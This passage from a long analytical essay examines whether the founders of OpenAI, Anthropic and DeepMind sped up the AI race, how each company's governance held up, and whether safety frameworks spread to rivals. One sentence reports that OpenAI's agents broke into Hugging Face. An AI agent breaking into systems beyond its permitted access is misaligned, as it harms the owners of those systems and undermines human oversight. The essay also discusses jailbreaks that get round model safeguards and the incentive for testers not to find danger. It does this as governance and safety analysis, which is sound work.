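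Other companies reacted modestly. That September, Nvidia published software for training models like GPT-2. In January 2020, Google unveiled Meena, a chatbot trained with about a third of the computing later used for GPT-3. Hao says that interest from Facebook (now Meta) and the big Chinese technology companies began with GPT-3.

Also in January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Amodei and other OpenAI researchers published a paper on scaling laws. They found that language models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters. A company could now estimate how much better a larger model would perform before paying to train it. DeepMind later found a better balance between parameters and data, which cut the computing power needed to match GPT-3 by about two-thirds, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*.

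GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 10,000 Nvidia chips at a time when a few dozen was considered a lot. Hao writes that some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, but Amodei wanted the largest possible lead. He planned to build the model as fast as possible and then take time before releasing it. OpenAI began offering access to outside developers that June.

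DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, later said that the company had begun working on large language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 added an organisational push. But Irving had come from OpenAI and, according to Hao, brought a memo arguing for this approach, so DeepMind's early start was not independent of OpenAI.

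At Google, the research head Jeff Dean urged colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Hao writes that executives did not agree until after ChatGPT was released. Google still trained PaLM, a larger model than GPT-3, before ChatGPT's release. Meta's leaders also turned down their researchers' requests for more resources, so the researchers gathered what computing power they could. In May 2022, Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3. That August, Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu released GLM-130B, which was probably better than GPT-3. According to Hao, China's technology giants added such models to their research without suspending other work.

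Anthropic influenced the timing of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. A June 2026 Reuters report, carried by Inside Retail, cites four people familiar with events who said OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November, Sam Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and ordered staff to release one as quickly as possible. One of them recalled the reaction as "we got to ship this in two weeks". Anthropic had kept Claude from the public since the spring, but OpenAI still rushed to release its own chatbot.

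Google's management then declared a "code red" and merged the company's two AI laboratories into Google DeepMind. Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, months before ChatGPT, but it flopped, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. After ChatGPT, Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's full resources into catching up. Chinese companies and investors began to fund very large models in earnest because they could now see how to earn the money back.

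### The charge against Anthropic's founders

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, a training programme for researchers, argues that Amodei and his colleagues acted as "moderate accelerationists". Ellen says they scaled GPT-2 and GPT-3 faster than anyone else would have and published enough about their methods for others to follow, then founded a competitor.

Ellen cites Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors, which proposed building a model ten times more capable than the best at the time and estimated the cost at $1 billion over 18 months. That July, Anthropic was the first to offer a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once. In October 2024, it was the first to release an agent that operated a web browser. Ellen admits that none of these products was a major advance on the state of the art and that Anthropic released models less recklessly than OpenAI. Ellen also says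 the case is deliberately one-sided.

Hao's reporting supports the financial part of the charge. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised even $1 billion to build an expensive technology without explaining clearly what it would be used for. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, nobody else spent on OpenAI's scale until after ChatGPT. She thinks spending that much required OpenAI's wealthy backers, its particular ideology and Altman's skill at raising money.

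Much of the charge, however, is about what Amodei's team did as employees of OpenAI, so it counts against the founding of OpenAI more than the founding of Anthropic. The evidence against Anthropic is the rush to launch ChatGPT and what came after. Reuters reports that Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, became popular, and OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex. By then each company was making the other move faster.

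### What the founders' defenders say

Many defenders reply that progress would have come anyway. Paul Christiano (2023) defends his own work at OpenAI this way in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. Critics say RLHF made chatbots commercially viable. Christiano answers that other methods worked nearly as well, and that the more useful RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone would develop it. He argues that ChatGPT had such a large effect because the public had not noticed how good language models already were, and that people would have found out eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

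Falling costs support his view. Rethink Priorities estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, compared with about $1.7 million for Meta's copy two years later. Much of the saving came from better chips, which Nvidia would have sold whether or not OpenAI existed. But Rethink Priorities also found that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for such a model, and didn't know how useful it would be until OpenAI published its work.

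Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in a comment on Christiano's post that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up RLHF in the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (he wrote "1.5 years"). He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of new investment. He was most worried that it had brought Google and Microsoft into the race, which means a larger n in the 2013 model.

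The defenders are right that rivals were building comparable models well before ChatGPT, but Hao is right that most of the investment came afterwards. How much the founders sped up the race depends on how soon something else would have prompted that investment.

Another defence is that holding back now could lead to a sudden jump later, because chipmakers keep improving their products and adding to the world's supply even when AI developers hold back. If the available computing power doubles every year and developers keep their training runs the same size for three years, they could then make the next run eight times larger. Researchers and governments would have little time to study the models in between. Christiano would rather the training runs for the first transformative systems cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden jump. He also expects most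 of the useful safety work to happen on systems that are close to being dangerous. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, takes the argument seriously but still advises against most work that mainly speeds up AI.

Ellen replies that the stockpile depends partly on AI companies. Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia raised production to meet the demand. A reckless developer could also use the same argument to justify racing. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, which collects the views of eleven experts, one adds that some safety problems take years to solve. For example, a problem might take 20 years without a human-level system to study and 10 years with one. If the world would survive only five years after somebody built that system, researchers would have to start well in advance, and building it sooner would take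 away time they need.

The stockpile argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now that developers are short of computing power. A founder in 2027 would bid for scarce chips and give suppliers another reason to make more.

For a prospective founder, the most important defence is that a careful leader may displace a careless one. 80,000 Hours accepts that an unusually responsible company could reduce risk by moving faster if it kept out less cautious projects. This is the table's 12% case, but so far events look more like the cases in which a newcomer joins and nobody leaves. The closest any company came to displacing another was in November 2023. After dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board briefly spoke to Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership. The board dropped the idea, and Altman was back within days.

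### How large was the speed-up?

The available estimates run from days to years, partly because they measure different things:

| Who | Cause | What it brought forward | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | The existence of OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |
| Rethink Priorities | OpenAI's papers on scaling laws and GPT-3 | Another team's discovery of either result | 6 months (90% range: 1 to 18) |
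| Reuters | Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot | The launch of ChatGPT | 3 to 4 months, if OpenAI would have kept to March 2023 |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Christiano, replying to Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models | Powerful AI | A few days |

Releasing a chatbot a few months early may not bring powerful AI forward by as much, because powerful AI also depends on chips, research and investment that were already growing. Habryka and Christiano came to agree that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, but they still disagreed about how many weeks sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result. Habryka thought this money was more likely than most AI investment to go towards general AI. Christiano attributed their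 wider disagreement to different views of history, saying that he thinks fundamentals largely decide how a technology develops and that Habryka gives more weight to chance and particular events.

Internal budgets would help to settle the question. If Google approved its large 2023 training runs before ChatGPT came out, the launch changed little there, but if it approved them in December 2022, Hao's account is stronger. Musk's lawsuit made many of OpenAI's emails public, but there has been no similar release from Google, Meta or the Chinese companies.

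It would also help to know how long discoveries stay secret. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine. If other laboratories often reach the same result during such delays, individual founders and papers matter less than Ellen thinks. Researchers could test the idea about stockpiled computing by checking whether training runs jump back to their earlier trend after a long slowdown. OpenAI's 2026 pause lasted only weeks, which is too short to tell.

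It would be evidence of displacement if a careless company spent less on its models when a more careful one took its customers. OpenAI spent more on its models after Claude Code's success, though one product is weak evidence.

Even with all these records, any estimate of the speed-up would still be partly a guess. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without OpenAI, founded in 2015, or Anthropic, founded in 2021. The companies' effects are also hard to separate from those of Google's research, Microsoft's money and Nvidia's chips, since each made the others more valuable.

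## Do founders keep control of what they founded?

A founder who joins the race to build advanced AI may speed it up, and gains control of one company. That is a bad trade if the founder later loses control of the company or abandons the purpose that justified starting it. Either can happen without the other. Sam Altman still runs OpenAI, but his co-founder Elon Musk went to court to argue that it had betrayed its purpose. DeepMind's founders sold the company within four years of starting it, but one of them, Demis Hassabis, still leads it.

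### Where the pressure comes from

The need for capital is usually the first threat to a founder's control. Suppose a founder owns a whole company and, in each funding round, sells new shares that amount to a fifth of it. Her stake falls to 80%, 64%, 51% and then 41%, so after the fourth round the other shareholders can outvote her. She can keep control by giving herself shares with extra votes, but investors accept this only when they badly want to invest. Even investors without votes have influence if the company will need more money from them. In a 2025 memo to staff about taking money from Gulf states, Dario Amodei wrote that the prospect of future investment could give investors "some soft power". He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without conditions, and to refuse any conditions that investors requested.

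Investors can also get vetoes by contract. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, certain decisions needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director chosen by preferred shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, says the decisions were listed in a secret agreement. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so a bare majority would not have been enough on its own.

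Employees often own shares too, and a delay that makes a model safer can cost them money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has a stake worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Most employees have far less, but their shares may be most of what they own.

A cloud supplier has a different kind of power. A developer without enough data centres of its own has to rent computing to train and run its models, and its supplier is often also an investor and a competitor. Microsoft has been OpenAI's supplier, investor and competitor. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic and own shares in it.

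Finally, staff can leave and take their knowledge with them. The threat of this sometimes protects a company's purpose. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees signed a petition and some resigned. But in 2023 OpenAI's staff used the same threat against the board that was supposed to guard the company's mission.

### DeepMind sells itself and asks for independence

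DeepMind had outstanding researchers and very little revenue when Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders continued to run the laboratory and obtained promises that Google would set up an ethics board and that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

Google never published the ethics board's membership, and later accounts mention only one meeting, in 2015. Musk attended it and helped found OpenAI that December. There is no public sign that the board ever stopped anything Google wanted to do.

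The founders then spent years trying to win back some independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had asked for a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google turned them down. It had little reason to agree, since it owned all the shares, supplied the computing and paid for the losses, which came to £477 million in 2019 alone. If the founders had resigned, they would have had to start again without Google's money or chips.

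Hassabis failed to get the independence he wanted for DeepMind, but when Google merged its two AI laboratories in 2023, it put him in charge of the result, with far more people and computing power than he had directed before. He lost if his purpose was to keep powerful AI out of one company's hands, but if he wanted a frontier developer to be run by someone who worries about the dangers, he did better than he might have at an independent DeepMind that could not afford to keep up.

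The promise about military work did not last either. In 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the change, so by then at least one founder no longer defended the original condition.

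### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman and loses

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid DeepMind's position by having no shareholders. The non-profit they set up in December 2015 had $1 billion in pledges and, as the founders' emails from that year show, no obligation to make money for anyone. By 2019 Altman needed much more money, so OpenAI created a subsidiary in which early investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion over time, as Murray and Andhov recount in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026).

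Formally, the non-profit's directors controlled the subsidiary, owed investors nothing beyond the capped return, and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

Microsoft quickly offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to go ahead if so many people left. If the directors had held out, they would have kept legal control of an organisation with hardly any staff, while its main supplier of computing employed the people who knew how to build its models. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

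Murray and Andhov, both law professors, conclude that commercial interests prevailed over the mechanism meant to hold OpenAI to its charter. The board's own conduct is a rival explanation. It gave the staff almost no reasons for its decision and had no permanent successor ready. It might have kept the staff's support if it had published its evidence and won over senior researchers beforehand. Even so, OpenAI is the only one of the three companies where the people responsible for protecting the company's purpose are known to have overruled management on anything important, and their decision lasted less than a week.

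State officials later had more success. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the non-profit would have given up control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, were examining the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. It completed the restructuring that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of a new public benefit corporation, Microsoft holds 27%, and employees and other investors hold 47%.

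The Foundation's control therefore depends on special rights, including the right to appoint the company's directors, rather than on its share of the votes. A safety committee under the Foundation can also halt a model's release, but nobody outside OpenAI has reported that it has used this power against management's wishes. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra is not an example, because the company's head of safety systems defended it. Murray and Andhov describe the resulting structure as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

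Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, wanted a court to rule that its leaders had no right to make these changes. He accused Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had enriched themselves with assets given for a public purpose. He asked the court to make them pay damages to OpenAI's charitable arm and to remove Altman from the board. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit for ever, that Musk had known this, and that he was suing because he had failed to get control of the company.

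After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims, so no court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust. Musk said he would appeal, but Murray and Andhov expect the appeal court to consider only timing. They think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a non-profit's obligations. Musk was the richest man in the world and a co-founder with his own copies of the early emails, but he did not get a ruling on whether the trust had been broken.

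### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and chose a different design for their own company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. If shareholders complain, this duty protects a director who voted to delay a profitable model, but it does not require the other directors to be cautious. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form does not make directors accountable to anyone else, and it added the trust to fill that gap.

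The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Since then the existing trustees have elected new ones, Anthropic says in consultation with the company, and each serves a one-year term. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. In October 2026 there were four:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
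- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist at Harvard.

The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). A trustee who might one day want to work for the company has a reason not to antagonise its management. None of the four remaining trustees is an AI safety researcher. One of the first five, Paul Christiano, was, but he left in 2024 to join what is now CAISI.

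The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors. They have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), and they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. To get a different decision, they have to choose directors who will make it.

Anthropic phased this power in over several years. As the business ethicist Ewan Kingston points out, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined it. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and the trustees had still not replaced him in early October. His departure left the board split between three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the casting vote in a tie, loops writes.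 In the months before Anthropic's share listing, he could therefore have defeated the trust's directors even if they had all voted against him.

It is harder to establish who can change the arrangement. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by lawyers who helped to design the trust, explains that a large enough majority of shareholders could override it, with the required majority rising over time. The designers included this override in case the experiment went badly. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the size of that majority or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Later, loops searched the company's certificate of incorporation and found no such override. The certificate lets shareholders convert the trust's special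 share into an ordinary one only if the trustees agree. If shareholders can abolish the trust without its consent, the rule must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret at the time.

### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the total raised at a record $81.3 billion. A listing normally weakens founders, because it spreads votes among strangers who want a return. Anthropic designed its listing to do the opposite. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes:

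| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors outside the trust's seats | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
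| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That comes to roughly 10% of the company. With the Class F share, they control just over half of the general vote, and they will keep that majority even after giving away the 80% of their stock they have pledged. New share issues do not dilute it, so Anthropic can keep raising money without its founders losing control, as a founder can by selling a fifth of her company in each round. The structure also denies votes to the two largest cloud suppliers among Anthropic's shareholders, though they still supply its computing.

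No single founder has this power. Each of the seven has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four can decide. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. Once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days in a row, a further 450 days pass before the company takes back the share for nothing, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. The trust would keep its seats. The board would also have three groups of directors elected in different years, so that a hostile investor could not replace the whole board at once, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

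While the founders remain, the trust's board majority is weaker than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a digest of a CTV News report, describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors by itself, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors, but makes an exception for companies with a controlling shareholder.

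Suppose the trustees come to believe that Dario Amodei is about to release a dangerous model and refuses to wait. Their three directors vote to replace him, and the founders' three vote to keep him. The seventh director decides, and the trustees cannot replace that director with someone firmer unless the committee agrees. Even if the trustees win the vote, the result may not last, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would let them defeat the board by voting, whereas OpenAI's founders and employees had to threaten to leave to defeat theirs in November 2023.

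The structure therefore protects the founders from investors much better than it protects the public from the founders. Someone who trusts the founders' judgment will approve of this, since outside shareholders have more reason than the founders to press for speed. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted in the same digest, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point.

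Public investors can exert pressure even without votes. Employees can now see every day what their shares are worth, and a falling price makes it harder to recruit and to pay for computing by issuing new stock. The money from the listing would pay for only about nine months of Anthropic's five largest computing deals once suppliers deliver all the contracted capacity. The company has at least been open about the conflict, warning investors in a draft prospectus seen by Reuters that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the value of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

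### Samin's criticism and Anthropic's answer

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, argued before the listing that Anthropic's governance was weak and opaque and that its staff should not rely on it. He pointed out that the company's agreement with its investors was secret and might prevent the trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive, which would give them less formal power than OpenAI's board had in 2023. He found no evidence that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trust had put on the board, cared much about catastrophic risks from AI. He also reported that some people at Anthropic did not know how much power the trust had. He thinks Anthropic's leaders can do what they consider necessary to stay at the frontier whatever the formal documents say, citing the company's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example.

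Anthropic's fullest defence of the trust is its original one, that directors who owe their seats to people with no financial stake have better incentives when a decision will affect the whole world. It has also called the trust an experiment, which is fair but hardly answers the charge of weakness. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei went further. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

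Samin's complaint about secrecy was right when he made it, and the listing has partly addressed it. Anyone can now read who elects which directors and how the founders use their votes. His complaint about weakness still applies, because it is up to Amodei whether he keeps his promise. Anthropic has held back models and put off training, but as far as anyone outside can tell, its management made those decisions. The trust and its directors are not known to have stopped anything that management wanted to do. They may have done so in private, or the executives may have dropped some plans because they expected the directors to object. Minutes of a disputed board vote would be better evidence than another description of the trust's powers.

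### How far three cases can go

OpenAI's failure shows that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive cannot always use it. The directors also needed staff who would stay and a supplier that would not hire those staff away. DeepMind's experience shows that a buyer's promise is hard to enforce once the buyer owns the whole company. Neither conclusion depends on how many companies there are.

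Two of the three arrangements have faced a serious test, and both failed. Two cases are too few to show how often such safeguards fail. Even if they held half the time, two out of two would fail by chance a quarter of the time. Anthropic's trust has not been tested publicly, so it counts as neither a failure nor a success.

The cases are not independent either. Musk helped to found OpenAI because of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. All three companies needed enormous computing power, hired from the same small group of researchers and competed with one another. Every frontier developer has faced substantial competition, so nobody can tell whether a better legal structure would have saved OpenAI's board or whether competition would have defeated any structure. The comparison may also leave out little-known companies whose safeguards worked so well that they refused the money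 or the risks needed to reach the frontier.

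## Do one company's safety practices spread to its rivals?

A founder who keeps control of a careful company still makes decisions only for that company. Founding such a company would achieve much more if competitors felt they had to match its precautions. People who hope for this effect call it a "race to the top."

A practice can reach a rival in at least five ways:

- Rivals may imitate it because it works. If one company finds a cheap way to block questions about making pathogens, others can build the same thing.
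- Customers may demand it. A bank that gets incident reports from one AI supplier can ask the next supplier for them too.
- Staff may bring it from their last employer, as Geoffrey Irving brought OpenAI's case for large language models to DeepMind.
- A company may find it embarrassing to do visibly less than a competitor.
- A company may expect a law to require the practice and want to be ready.

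Several of these can operate at once, so it is hard to tell how much credit the first company deserves.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Like every frontier safety framework, such a policy would list dangers and safeguards. It would also have a company delay further training or release of a model with a dangerous ability until the matching safeguards were ready.

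METR suggested an exception that would let a developer carry on without adequate safeguards if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Anthropic adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons.

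OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 companies besides Anthropic now have similar frameworks. They share a basic design. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

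Anthropic takes some of the credit, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their frameworks soon after it announced its own. But the timing does not prove that they copied Anthropic. In October 2023 OpenAI described a policy it was already preparing. It linked the work to voluntary commitments that AI companies had made at the White House in July, two months before Anthropic's announcement, and to the upcoming AI safety summit in Britain. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft board had also already reviewed the release of GPT-4.

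OpenAI knew of the idea, because it compared that board to responsible scaling policies by name. But it could have got the idea from METR rather than Anthropic. Dated drafts of OpenAI's policy would show how much it changed after Anthropic published. Adopting a framework today is even weaker evidence of imitation, since California, New York and the EU have begun to require one.

A more specific practice is a better test of whether practices spread, because two companies are less likely to develop it independently. Anthropic also reports that some companies have introduced filters similar to its own against bioweapons requests.

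### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, so he is defending his own work, but he is frank about where the old version failed.

Karnofsky gives three aims for these policies. The first is to make companies work harder on their safeguards, because falling short of a published standard would be embarrassing. The second is to make it easier for governments to require safeguards, because companies would already be using them. The third is to use public testing to help people agree on how dangerous AI models are and what would reduce the danger. He says that a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core aim.

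Karnofsky thinks the policy did most to strengthen defences against misuse, especially jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers gave priority to Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, largely because of pressure from the policy. The filters also needed work from many departments. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run, and partners that offer Claude on other platforms had to use them too. Some customers complained about blocked requests or asked for exemptions, so here customer demand worked against the safeguard. He believes that without the policy, only some teams would have made this work a priority, and the defences would have been weak.

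He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and Oliver Habryka, replying to the post, doubts it. Habryka estimates that someone can still jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly delay a serious attempt to build a biological weapon. He says he has spent only about five hours thinking about the question. Even if he is right about determined attackers, the filters may stop people who would give up sooner.

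Karnofsky calls the effect on security mixed. Anthropic hired more security staff and limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. But he worries that this work drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it meant stopping even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

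The stricter levels planned for future models caused the most trouble. People at Anthropic generally understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached certain abilities in weapons or AI research. The leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

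This distorted risk assessment. Concluding that a model had crossed the line would have triggered a pause that could greatly damage the company, so there was, he writes, "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but a company that commits to such a damaging pause gives its testers a reason not to find danger.

### Version 3 drops the implied promise

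Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates three things that the old policy had combined:

- Recommendations for the whole industry set out what would keep the risks low. Anthropic does not promise to follow all of them alone.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for Anthropic itself, which Karnofsky describes as ambitious but achievable.
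- Risk Reports assess the dangers of all the company's models, including those it uses only internally. Outsiders must review the reports once models become extremely capable.

Anthropic's policy no longer implies that the company would pause alone. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain in a Risk Report how the model's abilities and safeguards compare with competitors' and what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the same three parts.

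Karnofsky's main reason for the change is that people work harder towards a target they can reach. He writes that a runner finishes a race faster when trying for a personal record than when trying for a world record.

Karnofsky also thinks pausing alone would probably backfire. Long before a company can persuade anyone else that its models are dangerous, it may be unable to show that they are safe. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, although it had paid for a large randomised trial. A company that stopped at that point would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Karnofsky disagrees with people who compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would rather hold back together but none dares to do so alone. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would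 see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

Habryka calls the change a broken promise. He writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and that they dismissed his warnings that Anthropic could never protect its models from state-backed hackers and would have to weaken the standard. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was binding.

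*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a longer list of complaints from the campaigner Nathan Calvin, which includes version 3. Calvin adds that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on internal use. Dario Amodei responded by listing costly steps Anthropic had taken, including strict biological filters and a delay to its model Mythos.

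Critics conclude that the policy's central promise failed because of competition. Karnofsky says the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws, but his argument against a pause depends heavily on what competitors would do. He accepts that slowing down might be right if Anthropic could be sure the rest of the industry would do the same. The critics are therefore right on the main point. Although many competitors had their own frameworks by then, Anthropic still could not count on them to stop when it did.

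GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But it also worries that other companies will use version 3 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The pledge to let evaluators in

Rivals responded much faster to Anthropic's next big promise. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators access to its systems comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Embarrassment probably played a part, because the public had recently learned how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

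Evaluators had previously worked under stricter terms. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its account.

The companies did not give up that control easily. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential details, not approve whole reports.

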